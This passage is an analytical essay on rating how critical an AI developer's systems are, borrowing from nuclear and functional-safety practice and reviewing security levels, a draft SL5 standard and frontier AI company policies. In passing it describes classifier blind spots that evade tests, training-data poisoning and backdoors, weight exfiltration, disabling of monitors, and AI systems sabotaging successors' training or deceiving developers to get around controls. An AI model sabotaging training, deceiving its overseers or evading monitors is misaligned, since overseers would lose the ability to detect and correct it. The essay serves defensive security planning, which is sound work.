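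Analysts who rate critical systems usually assume a capable attacker, as Rowland and colleagues do in their third step, and the argument mostly holds for such an attacker. At an AI developer, the equivalent of process knowledge might be knowing which prompts the company uses to test its safeguards, and many employees would know them.

### The case for grades

Almost any computer can be degraded, so a broad yes-or-no test tends to include too many systems. The graded approach in the IAEA's guidance sets the strength of protection in proportion to the worst consequences of a compromise. Rowland and colleagues give the example of a firewall between two zones of a plant, the inner one at level 2 and the outer one at the less strict level 3. If an attacker compromised the firewall, the plant would lose a layer of defence, but the devices behind it would still work, and the attacker would need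 at least one more step to cause harm.

Rowland and colleagues therefore give the firewall level 2 on its inner side and level 3 on its outer side, and they see no reason to raise either. They also point out that a firewall matters only because of what is behind it, so one protecting an empty zone would need no level. Similarly, an AI safeguard's importance depends on what the model could do without it. But the firewall's moderate rating relies on other, independent barriers. If the safeguard is the only barrier between users and a dangerous answer, its compromise leads directly to harm.

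Grades also let operators act before a function is lost. The IAEA describes a plant whose policy requires two ways of removing heat while the reactor is running. If one becomes unavailable, the operator must stop the chain reaction, even though the other still works. An operator who recognised only "working" and "failed" would have no reason to act until both were unavailable.

Staff can act early only if they record data that shows the intermediate state. In Li and colleagues' model, a flood of traffic shows up in ordinary network records. A forged stop command looks normal in those records and shows up only in the content of industrial messages. The operator needs data on the physical process to detect a falsified water level. At an AI company, uptime records would show an outage but not a model that had started to give subtly wrong answers.

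### A safeguard classifier in four states

A safeguard classifier is a program that screens requests to a model. In an example with invented numbers, a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Most of the harmful ones concern fraud or similar crimes, but ten concern how to make a disease more dangerous, a much graver subject. When the classifier works, it stops all 1,000. Each day the developer also runs 200 harmful test prompts, none of which concern diseases.

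| State | Harmful requests let through per day | Severity if nobody corrects it | Time to detect | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 0 | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Blocks everything | 0, but 999,000 ordinary requests refused | Moderate | 10 minutes | 4 hours |
| Misses 5% at random | 50, with a grave one every two days on average | High | 1 day | 60 days |
| Misses one subject, unnoticed | 10, all of them grave | High | 90 days | 60 days |

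Time to harm is the interval between a compromise and the first serious damage. When the classifier blocks everything, customers complain at once, and engineers have almost four hours to restore service before anyone who depends on it is seriously harmed.

When it misses 5% at random, about ten of the 200 test prompts get through. The chance that it blocks all 200 is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, so the developer will almost certainly find the fault within a day. By then 50 harmful requests will have got through, and on average only half a request of the grave kind.

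When the classifier misses only the disease questions, its miss rate is five times lower, at 1%. But the daily test doesn't detect the problem, and 900 grave requests pass before an outside researcher reports it on day 90, a month after the first serious damage. The miss rate is a poor guide to severity here because it counts every harmful request equally.

Under a worst-state rule, the developer takes the highest severity in the table and rates the classifier high. A graded rule might lower a state's severity by one level if the developer would detect and correct it before harm followed. Blocking everything then falls to low and random misses fall to moderate, but the unnoticed gap stays high, so both rules give the classifier the same overall rating. An analyst who used a narrow yes-or-no test and asked only what happens when the classifier stops would look at the outage and wrongly rate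 the system moderate.

The two rules give different ratings to systems whose alterations the developer can reliably detect. Suppose a second, simpler filter compares requests with a fixed list of forbidden phrases, and another machine checks that list against a master copy every hour. Someone could delete all the phrases about diseases, but the developer would know within the hour. This filter is moderate under the graded rule but high under the worst-state rule, because its severity is the same if nobody corrects it.

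Detectability is a useful criterion, but it depends on the developer's monitoring as well as on the system. For example, two extra test prompts about diseases would probably have exposed the gap on the first day. Including detectability in a rating is therefore circular in the same way as including likelihood, because a developer might cut the monitoring that led to a system's lower rating.

One remedy is to count detection only if an attacker who controlled the system could not also disable the monitoring. The IAEA advises that strongly protected systems should not rely solely on more weakly protected ones. By that principle, the master copy and the machine that checks the second filter must both have the high rating. The graded rule then still saves money if one well-protected machine checks twenty filters, but very little if each filter needs its own machine.

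### Rating beforehand and responding afterwards

A developer can use grades to decide how strongly to protect a system and how to respond when something goes wrong. It has to choose the protection before it can know which state an attacker will cause, so rating the system by its worst reachable state makes sense. When staff respond to a fault, they can observe the state, and treating every fault as the worst one would be wasteful and sometimes harmful. If the classifier blocks everything, they can restore the previous version. If it misses 5%, they can send borderline requests to human reviewers while engineers repair it.

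Separating the rating from the response removes much of the dispute, because the worries about inspection, bargaining and capable attackers mostly concern the rating, while the case for early action concerns the response. The IAEA's graded approach already gives different functions different levels of protection and sets each level by the worst consequences, without a separate level for every degree of damage to one function.

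Choosing a response by the observed state doesn't work when nobody has noticed the alteration. Often staff know only part of what happened. They might find that an intruder had access to the classifier's training data for a week, but be unable to say what the intruder changed. The IAEA's definition describes an undetected compromise, whereas here staff know about the compromise but are uncertain of its effect. The sensible response is to treat the function as indeterminate until someone has verified it. For infected control equipment, NSS 33-T describes stopping the spread, rebuilding the system and checking its integrity before returning it to service. This works only if the developer has a clean copy and a reliable way to check it.

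Operators may also call a serious fault minor to avoid losing revenue by withdrawing a service. They can reduce this temptation by writing down in advance which measurements trigger which response, and by giving the decision to people who are not responsible for revenue.

The separation leaves open which states count as reachable. Under a worst-state rule, an owner can obtain a lower rating by arguing that nobody could alter its system unnoticed, so the old dispute over grades becomes a dispute over reachability. Rowland and colleagues regard indeterminate states as inherently unbounded, so no analyst can list them all. It therefore seems right to presume that undetected alteration is possible and to make the owner prove otherwise.

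Analysts can still search for states methodically. Hewes lists four ways in which a control action can cause harm, taken from a method of hazard analysis called STPA:

- Nobody provides the action when it is needed, or nobody follows it.
- Someone provides an unsafe action.
- The action comes too early, too late or out of order.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

The third item suggests a state missing from the table above, in which the classifier correctly identifies a harmful request but only after the model has sent its answer.

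Some functions can do only limited harm however someone alters them, so presuming that alteration is possible does not make every system critical. The IAEA tells operators to consider whether they can define a function in a way that holds under all conditions, and to do more analysis or assign a higher significance if they cannot. The harm from a classifier that can only allow or block requests is fairly easy to bound. At worst, it lets through everything the model would answer or blocks every request, and an analyst can estimate the harm from each without knowing how an attacker would alter the program. A model that writes and runs code on the developer's own network has no apparent limit of this kind, so by the IAEA's advice it should get the higher rating.

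## Systems that have no fixed safe state

Dangerous machines usually have a safe state, chosen in advance, that operators can switch them to even when unsure what has gone wrong. A factory worker who doesn't know why a press is malfunctioning can still cut its power. Many AI systems have no such state, and a developer that assumes they do will underestimate how critical they are.

### A reactor and a car

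The term "safe state" comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with protective equipment that has to work correctly. Its main standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997) defines a safe state as the state of the "equipment under control" when safety is achieved, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. The equipment under control is the machine, plant or vehicle, not the computer that runs it.

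For a nuclear reactor, the familiar safe state is shutdown. Control rods enter the core and absorb neutrons, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. But the fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, at first roughly 6% of full power. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 180 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if nothing carries the heat away. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed after the earthquake, but three cores melted after the tsunami cut the power for cooling. Under the IEC's definition of a safe state, equipment may have to pass through intermediate safe states before reaching the final one, and some safe states last only while someone keeps controlling the equipment.

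The equivalent for a self-driving car is the minimal risk condition, a term from J3016, SAE International's standard on driving automation. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, gives SAE's definition: a person or the automated system brings the vehicle to this condition to make a crash less likely when a trip cannot or should not continue. The right condition depends on the road and the fault. In *Minimal risk condition*, a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault pulls onto the hard shoulder and stops gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might halt at once. Under UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for United Nations guidance, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, but how it gets there can vary.

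An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticises SAE's definition of the minimal risk condition for depending on what the automated system can do at the time. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors a car needs to find the shoulder, the best it can do may be to stop in a traffic lane. But if that stop counts as the minimal risk condition, any car that can stop always reaches it, however badly designed. The essay therefore separates the *attainable* condition, which the automated system can reach in its present state, from the *expected* condition, which a working system could reach with the same vehicle on the same road. After the deer strike, the expected condition is still the shoulder, so the system has failed to reach it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both conditions may be a stop in the lane. The essay concedes that the boundary between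 the automated system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw.

AI developers need the same distinction, because otherwise they could describe whatever they managed to do after a breach as a safe state.

### What a safe state requires

The reactor and the car both meet three requirements:

- The hazard is known. Engineers design a safety function against a specific hazardous event, such as a core melting or a car hitting something.
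- The condition is measurable. Instruments report the reactor's neutron levels and coolant temperature, or the car's speed and position.
- There is a way to reach it. The reactor has control rods and cooling pumps. For cars, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) sets minimum requirements and test procedures for two simple stopping manoeuvres.

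IEC 61508 defines a safety function partly by its link to a specific hazardous event. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, repeats this definition. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

### Training infrastructure

An attacker who tampers with a training cluster usually hurts nobody immediately, unless the system being trained acts on the world while it learns. TR 5469 warns of systems that try random actions while still connected to a dangerous process. In that case, stopping the training run removes the immediate danger.

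More often the harm comes through the finished models. Altered data or code can introduce a fault into one model, and the developer may pass the fault on to every model it fine-tunes from that one or trains to imitate it. The cluster's instruments show nothing unusual, because the machines are working correctly and only the data or code is wrong.

Stopping the run prevents further damage to the model but doesn't repair it. To repair it, engineers have to return to a sound checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved during training before the model learned from any altered data. Suppose they discover at the end of day 50 that someone has been altering the data. If their logs show that the alterations began on day 20, they can resume from the day 19 checkpoint and lose 31 days of work. If the logs show only that an intruder had access from day 5, they have to return to the day 4 checkpoint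 and lose 46 days. If the data was altered before training began, they have no sound checkpoint.

Removing the fault by retraining the model is difficult. In ordinary safety software, engineers match each risk with a countermeasure that they can usually test separately. TR 5469 explains that in machine learning, data added to reduce one risk can also affect the measures against others. The corrected model is in effect a new model, so the developer has to test all of it again.

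A developer could still define something close to a safe state for training, in which no model in use or in storage derives from the corrupted material. To check this, the developer would need a reliable record of which data and earlier weights went into each model. It would also need to know what was corrupted and when, and this information is often missing.

### Copied weights

A developer can describe the state it wants after its model's weights are stolen, which is that nobody has a usable copy without permission. But it can't easily check whether this is true, because copying leaves the original unchanged. It also can't restore that state, because deleting the original doesn't affect the thief's copy.

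The theft of other secrets can be easier to recover from. If someone steals a password, the owner can change it, and the stolen one stops working because the owner still controls the system that checks it. Stealing model weights is also a loss of confidentiality, but it has no recovery state, because the weights run on any suitable computer without the developer's cooperation.

Encryption can keep some thefts from causing harm. A thief who gets only an encrypted file can't use it if the key never leaves protected hardware. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked AI security priorities by importance. Hardware that protects weights and other components during use came fourth, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights came eighth. Neither would help once someone had a readable copy.

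There is a safe state while the theft is still in progress. If the weights take up one terabyte and the network limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, copying them takes about 22 hours. An operator who cuts the connection after two hours leaves the thief with about 9% of the file, which is probably of little use. After 22 hours, cutting the connection cannot stop the theft. The developer can still change its credentials, close the route the thief used and warn the authorities, but these steps leave it far from the expected condition.

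The harm may decrease over time, since a stolen model loses some of its value as better models become widely available or as defenders fix the weaknesses it could exploit. But the developer doesn't control how fast that happens, and the thief may be able to improve the copy with further training.

### Deployed outputs

IEC 61508 defines a safe state as a state of the equipment under control, and the maker of an industrial press knows what that equipment is. The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't, because customers decide whether an answer goes into a school essay, a payment system or a hospital's emergency desk. The same list of weaknesses in a company's servers helps an administrator repair them and an intruder exploit them, so the developer can't tell from the text alone whether the system has reached a safe state.

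Detecting a fault also requires a description of correct behaviour, and for most outputs no complete description exists. According to TR 5469, machine learning replaces a formal specification with the choice of training data and the loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training). Vague specifications can even undermine the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because engineers use the specification to define the safety function. Developers can test for particular bad answers, but passing those tests doesn't show that the model has returned to its intended behaviour.

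Narrow outputs are easier to handle. If a model only sets the position of a valve, engineers can define the acceptable range and put a simple conventional program between the model and the valve to reject anything outside it. TR 5469 calls this arrangement a safety cage. If the range is too tight, the model ends up copying the program that limits it, and there is little point in using the model. A fixed range may also be insufficient for equipment that responds slowly, such as a heavy lift that needs time to brake, because the program has to intervene while the equipment can still reach a safe state.

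Switching off the model is not always safe, because people may depend on it. For a hospital that uses a model to sort emergency patients, the safe state is one in which staff can still sort patients safely. The hospital can probably cope without the model if nurses keep and practise a manual procedure, but an outage could kill someone if it has cut the staff who used to do the work. Whether switching off is safe therefore depends on the customer, and this can change even if the developer changes nothing.

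### What standards and infrastructure research offer

TR 5469 describes methods for using AI in safety functions and sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as further testing. For class III, no known set of methods reduced the risk sufficiently when the report came out. Deep learning models are more likely to be in class II or III, even if the software libraries they use are in class I.

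Its successor is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series still in preparation. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, part 1 will set requirements both for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system. Part 3 gives examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

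The third edition of IEC 61508 is also unfinished as of October 2026. The vote on its general requirements (IEC, 2026) and its definitions (IEC, 2026) is due to close on 13 November. The draft scope published by BSI covers class I software, and class II only in combination with TS 22440. Class III appears to remain outside that scope.

These standards give much less guidance on attacks. TR 5469 doesn't address how to control malicious action, and the new IEC 61508 covers it only in the requirements for hazard and risk analysis. According to BSI, the TS 22440 series will include general considerations on how security threats affect the safety of an AI system. But functional safety deals with harm to health, property and the environment from equipment that someone operates, so it probably won't give developers a safe state for stolen weights.

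Research on critical infrastructure deals more directly with containment. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) review how frontier AI changes security in sectors such as energy, water and healthcare, and call for "bounded deployment". Operators would restrict what an AI system may do and connect to, require human approval for some actions, and keep a way to roll changes back. They would also measure how long it takes to contain a problem after detecting it. Much AI security research assumes offline evaluation and controlled test environments, whereas infrastructure operators have to keep services running, often with models they cannot inspect.

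One hypothetical scenario in the review concerns an AI assistant that advises electricity grid staff. An attacker corrupts a document source that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator follows the advice. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, so the staff have to find and correct those copies as well as stop the assistant. The review is qualitative. It is useful for deciding what to check, but it doesn't show how much each measure would reduce the harm.

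### Four fallbacks

If a system has no fixed safe state, its developer can prepare other ways to limit harm, such as restoring an earlier checkpoint, switching to a weaker model, taking away the model's tools or handing the work to people.

Restoring a trusted checkpoint protects the integrity of the service, but the developer needs good evidence that the copy predates the compromise and needs to have stored it where the attacker couldn't alter it. Restoration may also bring back weaknesses that later training had fixed, so an attacker who knows about one of them might provoke a rollback to exploit it. And restoration does nothing about the answers the compromised model has already given.

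A weaker fallback model mainly protects availability. Railway signalling has a precedent, which Electropedia's *safe fall-back state* (2017) defines as a safe state with reduced functionality that follows a safety reaction. TR 5469 similarly describes a monitor that switches to a less capable, non-AI backup when it detects unsafe conditions. A conventional program can rarely answer open-ended questions, so the backup for a service that does will usually be another model. If the developer trained both models on the same corrupted data, or trained the small one to imitate the large one, both may have the same backdoor. TR 5469 recommends diversity in training data, development teams and hardware to reduce shared faults, though this costs money and makes the backup's behaviour less familiar to users.

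The switch also depends on a monitor detecting the problem, and classifiers often fail silently by giving wrong answers with high confidence. TR 5469 therefore considers how independent an AI monitor is of the system it checks.

Many models can now run code, send messages or change files. A developer can limit what a model does directly by withdrawing these tools, while still letting it answer questions. This is probably the best first response when an AI agent behaves strangely, provided that a separate system enforces the permissions and the agent can't restore them. But it can leave a job half done, such as moving a database between servers. The model can also still give bad advice, which was all the assistant did in the grid scenario.

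Under J3016, a car at level 3 of automation can prompt a person to take over, while a car at level 4 must reach the minimal risk condition by itself. According to Connected Automated Driving's *dynamic driving task fallback*, some level 3 cars can reach this condition automatically in some circumstances, such as when the road has a clear shoulder, but they can't guarantee it in all of them. An AI service that relies on a person to catch its failures is in much the same position as a level 3 car.

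People can also make things worse by taking over. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road, can't understand why the automated car is driving so carefully, and takes control. A full takeover can also require too many people. If a service handles a million requests a day and a person needs two minutes for each, it would take more than 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Human takeover is realistic for a small number of important decisions, if the people still have the skills and information to make them.

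These fallbacks don't help once an attacker has copied a model's weights. They can reasonably lower the rating of other systems, but, as with monitoring, only if an attacker who controlled the system couldn't also disable the fallback. The fallback therefore needs the higher rating that the system would have had without it.

### Replacing the safe-state question

When a system has no fixed safe state, an analyst can still ask what would need to be done after a compromise and whether anyone could do it. The most important question is whether the harm can be reversed. Changing a password takes minutes and restoring a checkpoint may take weeks of computing, but no one can recall copied weights. The test has to be whether someone could restore the expected condition, because the attainable condition can always be reached by definition. The test also applies only to serious harm, so a server isn't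 critical just because a chat history deleted from it can't be recovered.

The further a fault spreads, the more there is to reverse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a compromised coding model puts a security flaw into one in every 1,000 of its code changes, and customers accept 200,000 changes a day. That adds 200 flaws a day, so if the developer notices after 30 days, customers' software has 6,000 flaws, and withdrawing the model removes none of them. An analyst should therefore count the models, copies and customers that a fault could reach, and the other systems that reuse the output. Many organisations that look independent may rely on the same model and fail together.

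The longer a harm takes to show, the further the fault can spread before anyone responds. In the coding example, detecting the fault after an hour would leave about eight flaws to find. Delay can also make a reversible harm irreversible. If a developer deletes each checkpoint after 60 days and a fault shows after 90, there may be no sound copy left to restore.

The last question is who depends on the service to keep running and who depends on its answers to be right. Switching off a faulty model during an incident protects people who would trust its wrong answers but harms people who can't work without it. A developer should record both kinds of dependence. For important uses it will have to ask customers, because it can't tell from its own servers whether a hospital, for example, still has a manual procedure.

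Averaging the answers into a score would be a mistake. Nobody depends on the output of an archived model, but the archive should still count as critical if theft of the model could do severe and irreversible harm.

The answers are harder to check than a threshold in megawatts, but drills would provide some evidence. Engineers can time how long it takes to restore a checkpoint, trace every model descended from a given dataset, or have a customer work for a day without the service. If a developer has never tried a fallback, the analyst should rate the system as if the fallback would fail.

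## Where AI security standards, company policies and laws draw the line

A developer could identify its critical systems by asking how far the harm from a compromise of each one would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. Most published rules for frontier AI don't start from these questions. Security researchers have graded the attackers that a developer should be able to stop, companies have graded how dangerous their models are, and lawmakers have written general duties and lists of incidents to report. These choices show what each group considers critical, and nearly all the rules put the theft of model weights first.

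### A scale of attackers

RAND, a US research organisation, introduced the security levels SL1 to SL5 in 2024. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers mapped 38 ways to attack a developer and estimated how feasible each was, for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to states. Each level describes protection that would probably stop one class of attacker:

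| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
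| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels in the table describe how strong the protection is, not how much harm a theft would do. Protecting an asset at SL5 doesn't make it critical, and someone has to decide separately whether it deserves that protection. RAND left that decision open, and excluded models whose weights nobody considers critical to secure.

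Federal impact levels take the opposite approach, grading the harm first and considering the attacker later. Harm and attacker capability are only loosely related. An asset that could do great harm in the wrong hands tends to attract more capable attackers, but altering a hospital's triage model could kill patients even if no state has any interest in doing so. SL2 might be enough to keep out the people who would try, though the harm would still be severe if they succeeded.

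The original scale also covers only confidentiality, meaning protection against the theft, copying and imitation of weights. RAND's researchers considered integrity and availability important but outside their scope. Some people now use the top level to cover these too. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who helped create the scale, proposes a national programme to secure AI assets from "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". A developer that claims to have reached SL4 should therefore say which threats it is protecting against. For example, a limit on outgoing traffic can stop someone copying weights, but not sending corrupted data in.

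### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A thief may also want to know how a developer made its model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who obtained two years of progress would need an eighth of the computing to reach the same performance. Rivals might therefore want these methods, although a single theft would rarely yield that much progress.

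Weights take up terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers, while a training method may fit on one page and has copies in code, chat messages, documents and the memories of the people who use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways a training method can leak. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence, such as getting an employee to talk, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

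This is hard to handle with any method that rates systems one by one, because the secret is not confined to one system. An ordinary chat server might hold as much of it as the training cluster. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that fewer people and machines hold all of it. The first two of their five levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal data classification and programmes to detect disloyal insiders. The top two may require isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and a developer may need government help to reach them.

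These measures are added to those that protect the weights, partly because the weights reveal some of the methods. The two levels can differ. A developer might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thinks attackers want the weights more.

Like the original scale, this one deals with confidentiality. It does not specify which secrets deserve which level, and that is hard for a developer to judge. A thief with a stolen method still needs computers, data and staff, so the harm to the public is slower and less certain than with stolen weights. The theft of a method will often do less damage than the theft of a model, but it is just as irreversible, because nobody can make a rival forget what it has learned.

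### What the SL5 Standard protects

Thiergart and colleagues go further than RAND and name confidentiality, integrity and availability as objectives. Their standard is a preliminary draft, numbered 0.1, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. It applies the three objectives to four kinds of critical asset:

- covered models, which are the frontier models that a developer designates as needing SL5 protection
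- research and software that could help an adversary build something comparable
- inputs, which an attacker could use to poison a model or plant a backdoor
- outputs, which a rival could use to imitate a model or work out how it operates

Including inputs accounts for the harm someone could do by putting bad data into the data pipeline. An analyst who considered only secrecy would rate the pipeline low, because much training data comes from public web pages.

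The four kinds of asset do not get equal protection. The developer keeps its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. The Weight Enclaves inside that network have stricter rules. Each sits in a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and researchers may not write and run code interactively there. The last defence is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, which is meant to hold even if nobody notices the attack. The draft doesn't specify the limit, but at 1 megabit per second, for example, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 93 days.

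That limit works because weights are far larger than anything else that has to leave the enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues say that a developer needs other controls if this stops being true. It does little to protect small secrets, since a 100-kilobyte description of a training method would get through the same connection in less than a second. It also would not stop a rival from learning from the model's outputs, because it has to let useful outputs through.

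To protect integrity, the draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until software has screened it, with people reviewing what the software flags. It treats poisoned training data as malicious code. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, and ask developers to fund research into better ones. They consider the integrity of inputs critical but do not yet know how to protect it to the level in the draft's title.

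The draft gives availability the least attention. It suggests that developers consider using several suppliers for components, and it leaves open how to provide backups for encryption devices that fail closed, meaning that they block all traffic when they break. Failing closed protects secrecy but causes an outage. That is a sensible trade for the draft's main use case, a laboratory whose AI systems are close to doing AI research on their own, because a day without research injures nobody, but it would be a bad one for a service that hospitals depend on. The draft avoids this problem because the public can't reach any part of the protected network.

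### Who decides, and which threats they count

The developer decides which models are covered. Like the grid owners who reported no critical assets, it is tempted to leave some out, because models that aren't covered can run outside the enclaves, where research is easier. Its own chief security officer or site manager also certifies the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such private certification provides meaningful assurance.

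For AI developers' buildings, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from the construction rules that US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for handling secrets, which cover things like soundproofing, alarms and shielding against radio signals. Which rules apply depends on whether the developer is worried only about the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, stolen algorithms and AI systems acting on their own. A developer that rates its systems only for confidentiality could therefore put up the wrong building, and would find out too late to fix it quickly.

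The draft grades employees as well as machines. Every position gets one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to covered models and security-critical infrastructure. The obligations in the access agreements build up as follows:

| Level | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard non-disclosure agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring |
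| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also accepting two-person approval and giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Also following special rules for custodians of weights and restrictions after leaving |

Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected areas unescorted, and they must go in pairs. When two people approve an operation on the weights, at least one must be at SenL-5.

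Grading people makes sense because an insider with enough access can cause all three kinds of loss. But the top of this scale is based on custody of the weights. An engineer who writes the tests for a release decision may never need access to the weights, but could still cause a dangerous model to be released by falsifying a result. The level assigned to that job depends on whether the developer counts its evaluation systems as security-critical infrastructure.

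### Anthropic's capability thresholds

SL5 protection is expensive, so a developer needs a rule for when to apply it, usually a capability threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its original policy as "if-then": if a model passed a certain level of dangerous ability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and the theft of weights.

The current approach is less binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its four thresholds, with the security measures most relevant here, are:

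| What the AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
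| Commit sabotage from a trusted position that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Publish assessments of the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Compartments, code review, monitoring and evidence of good behaviour |
| Automate, or greatly speed up, the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research and logs of all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, plus controls on the most privileged insiders |

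SL4 appears only in the right-hand column, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. For the second threshold, the gap between that column and the company's own plan is large. SL4 is supposed to withstand state-level operations, while the company's plan starts from ASL-3, an existing package of Anthropic safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded both sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop.

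Anthropic argues that one careful company cannot make the industry safe, because if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It promises to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model above the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay would last until it could make a strong safety argument. The strength of protection therefore depends partly on what rivals do. This makes some sense even if only consequences matter, because stealing a model does less additional harm if the thief could have taken an equally capable one from a careless competitor. But a developer would then need to know how good its competitors' security is, and each could use the others' weakness as a reason not to improve.

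The thresholds cover integrity, since both rows that mention SL4 call for developers to prevent catastrophic harm from modified weights as well as stolen ones. The third row applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, along with a moderate ability to act alone and conceal what they are doing. It doesn't depend on knowledge of weapons. Anthropic expects it to apply first to models used inside AI companies, where they might interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

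Of these thresholds, this one comes closest to a criticality rating. The same model could be above it when reviewing the developer's code and below it when answering questions about cooking. Anthropic also says that irreversible sabotage would generally mean unnoticed sabotage, which fits the IAEA's view that undetected alteration is the worst effect of a compromise. But the row is about AI systems, and the ordinary software that stores test results has no threshold of its own.

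None of the four thresholds concerns an outage, because Anthropic limits the policy to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The failure of one company's service would rarely cause such harm. An outage could still kill people, and would then count as high-impact under the federal definitions.

### What Anthropic does in practice

The security controls a company pays for are also evidence of what it thinks is critical. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of planned ASL-3 security measures. Several concern access to model weights, including approval by more than one person, temporary permissions, and fake weights to bait intruders. Others protect integrity, such as requiring a record of where each software package came from. The list has detailed plans for keeping attackers out but much less about keeping a service running.

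Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also considers subversion. It concludes that the risk that someone has deliberately trained a model to pursue harmful aims is low. It lists weight security among the measures that would block a model from misbehaving, so the same protection guards against both outside thieves and the model itself. These are a company's conclusions about its own models, and failing to find a backdoor is only weak evidence that a model doesn't have one.

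*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, so it isn't entirely clear how much Anthropic paused.

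According to Mathur, Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It is also replacing other companies' software with its own. In practice, then, Anthropic treats more than the systems where it stores model weights as critical. It says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number doesn't show how many affected anything important.

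### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers use the same logic but set different thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Models that reached High needed sufficient safeguards before release, and those that reached Critical also needed them during development. Safeguards during development matter for security because someone can steal a model before its release.

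Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 used RAND's scale directly. It recommended roughly SL2 for a model that could help people make mass-casualty weapons, and roughly SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These levels are fairly close to Anthropic's recommendations, since SL2 is the level for opportunistic professionals. The two companies agreed more about how dangerous each capability is than about what to promise. Google DeepMind's security levels, like RAND's, mainly addressed preventing the exfiltration of model weights.

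### Public rules

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm caused when a catastrophic risk comes about. The third is loss of control over a model, if it causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, except in a test designed to provoke such deception.

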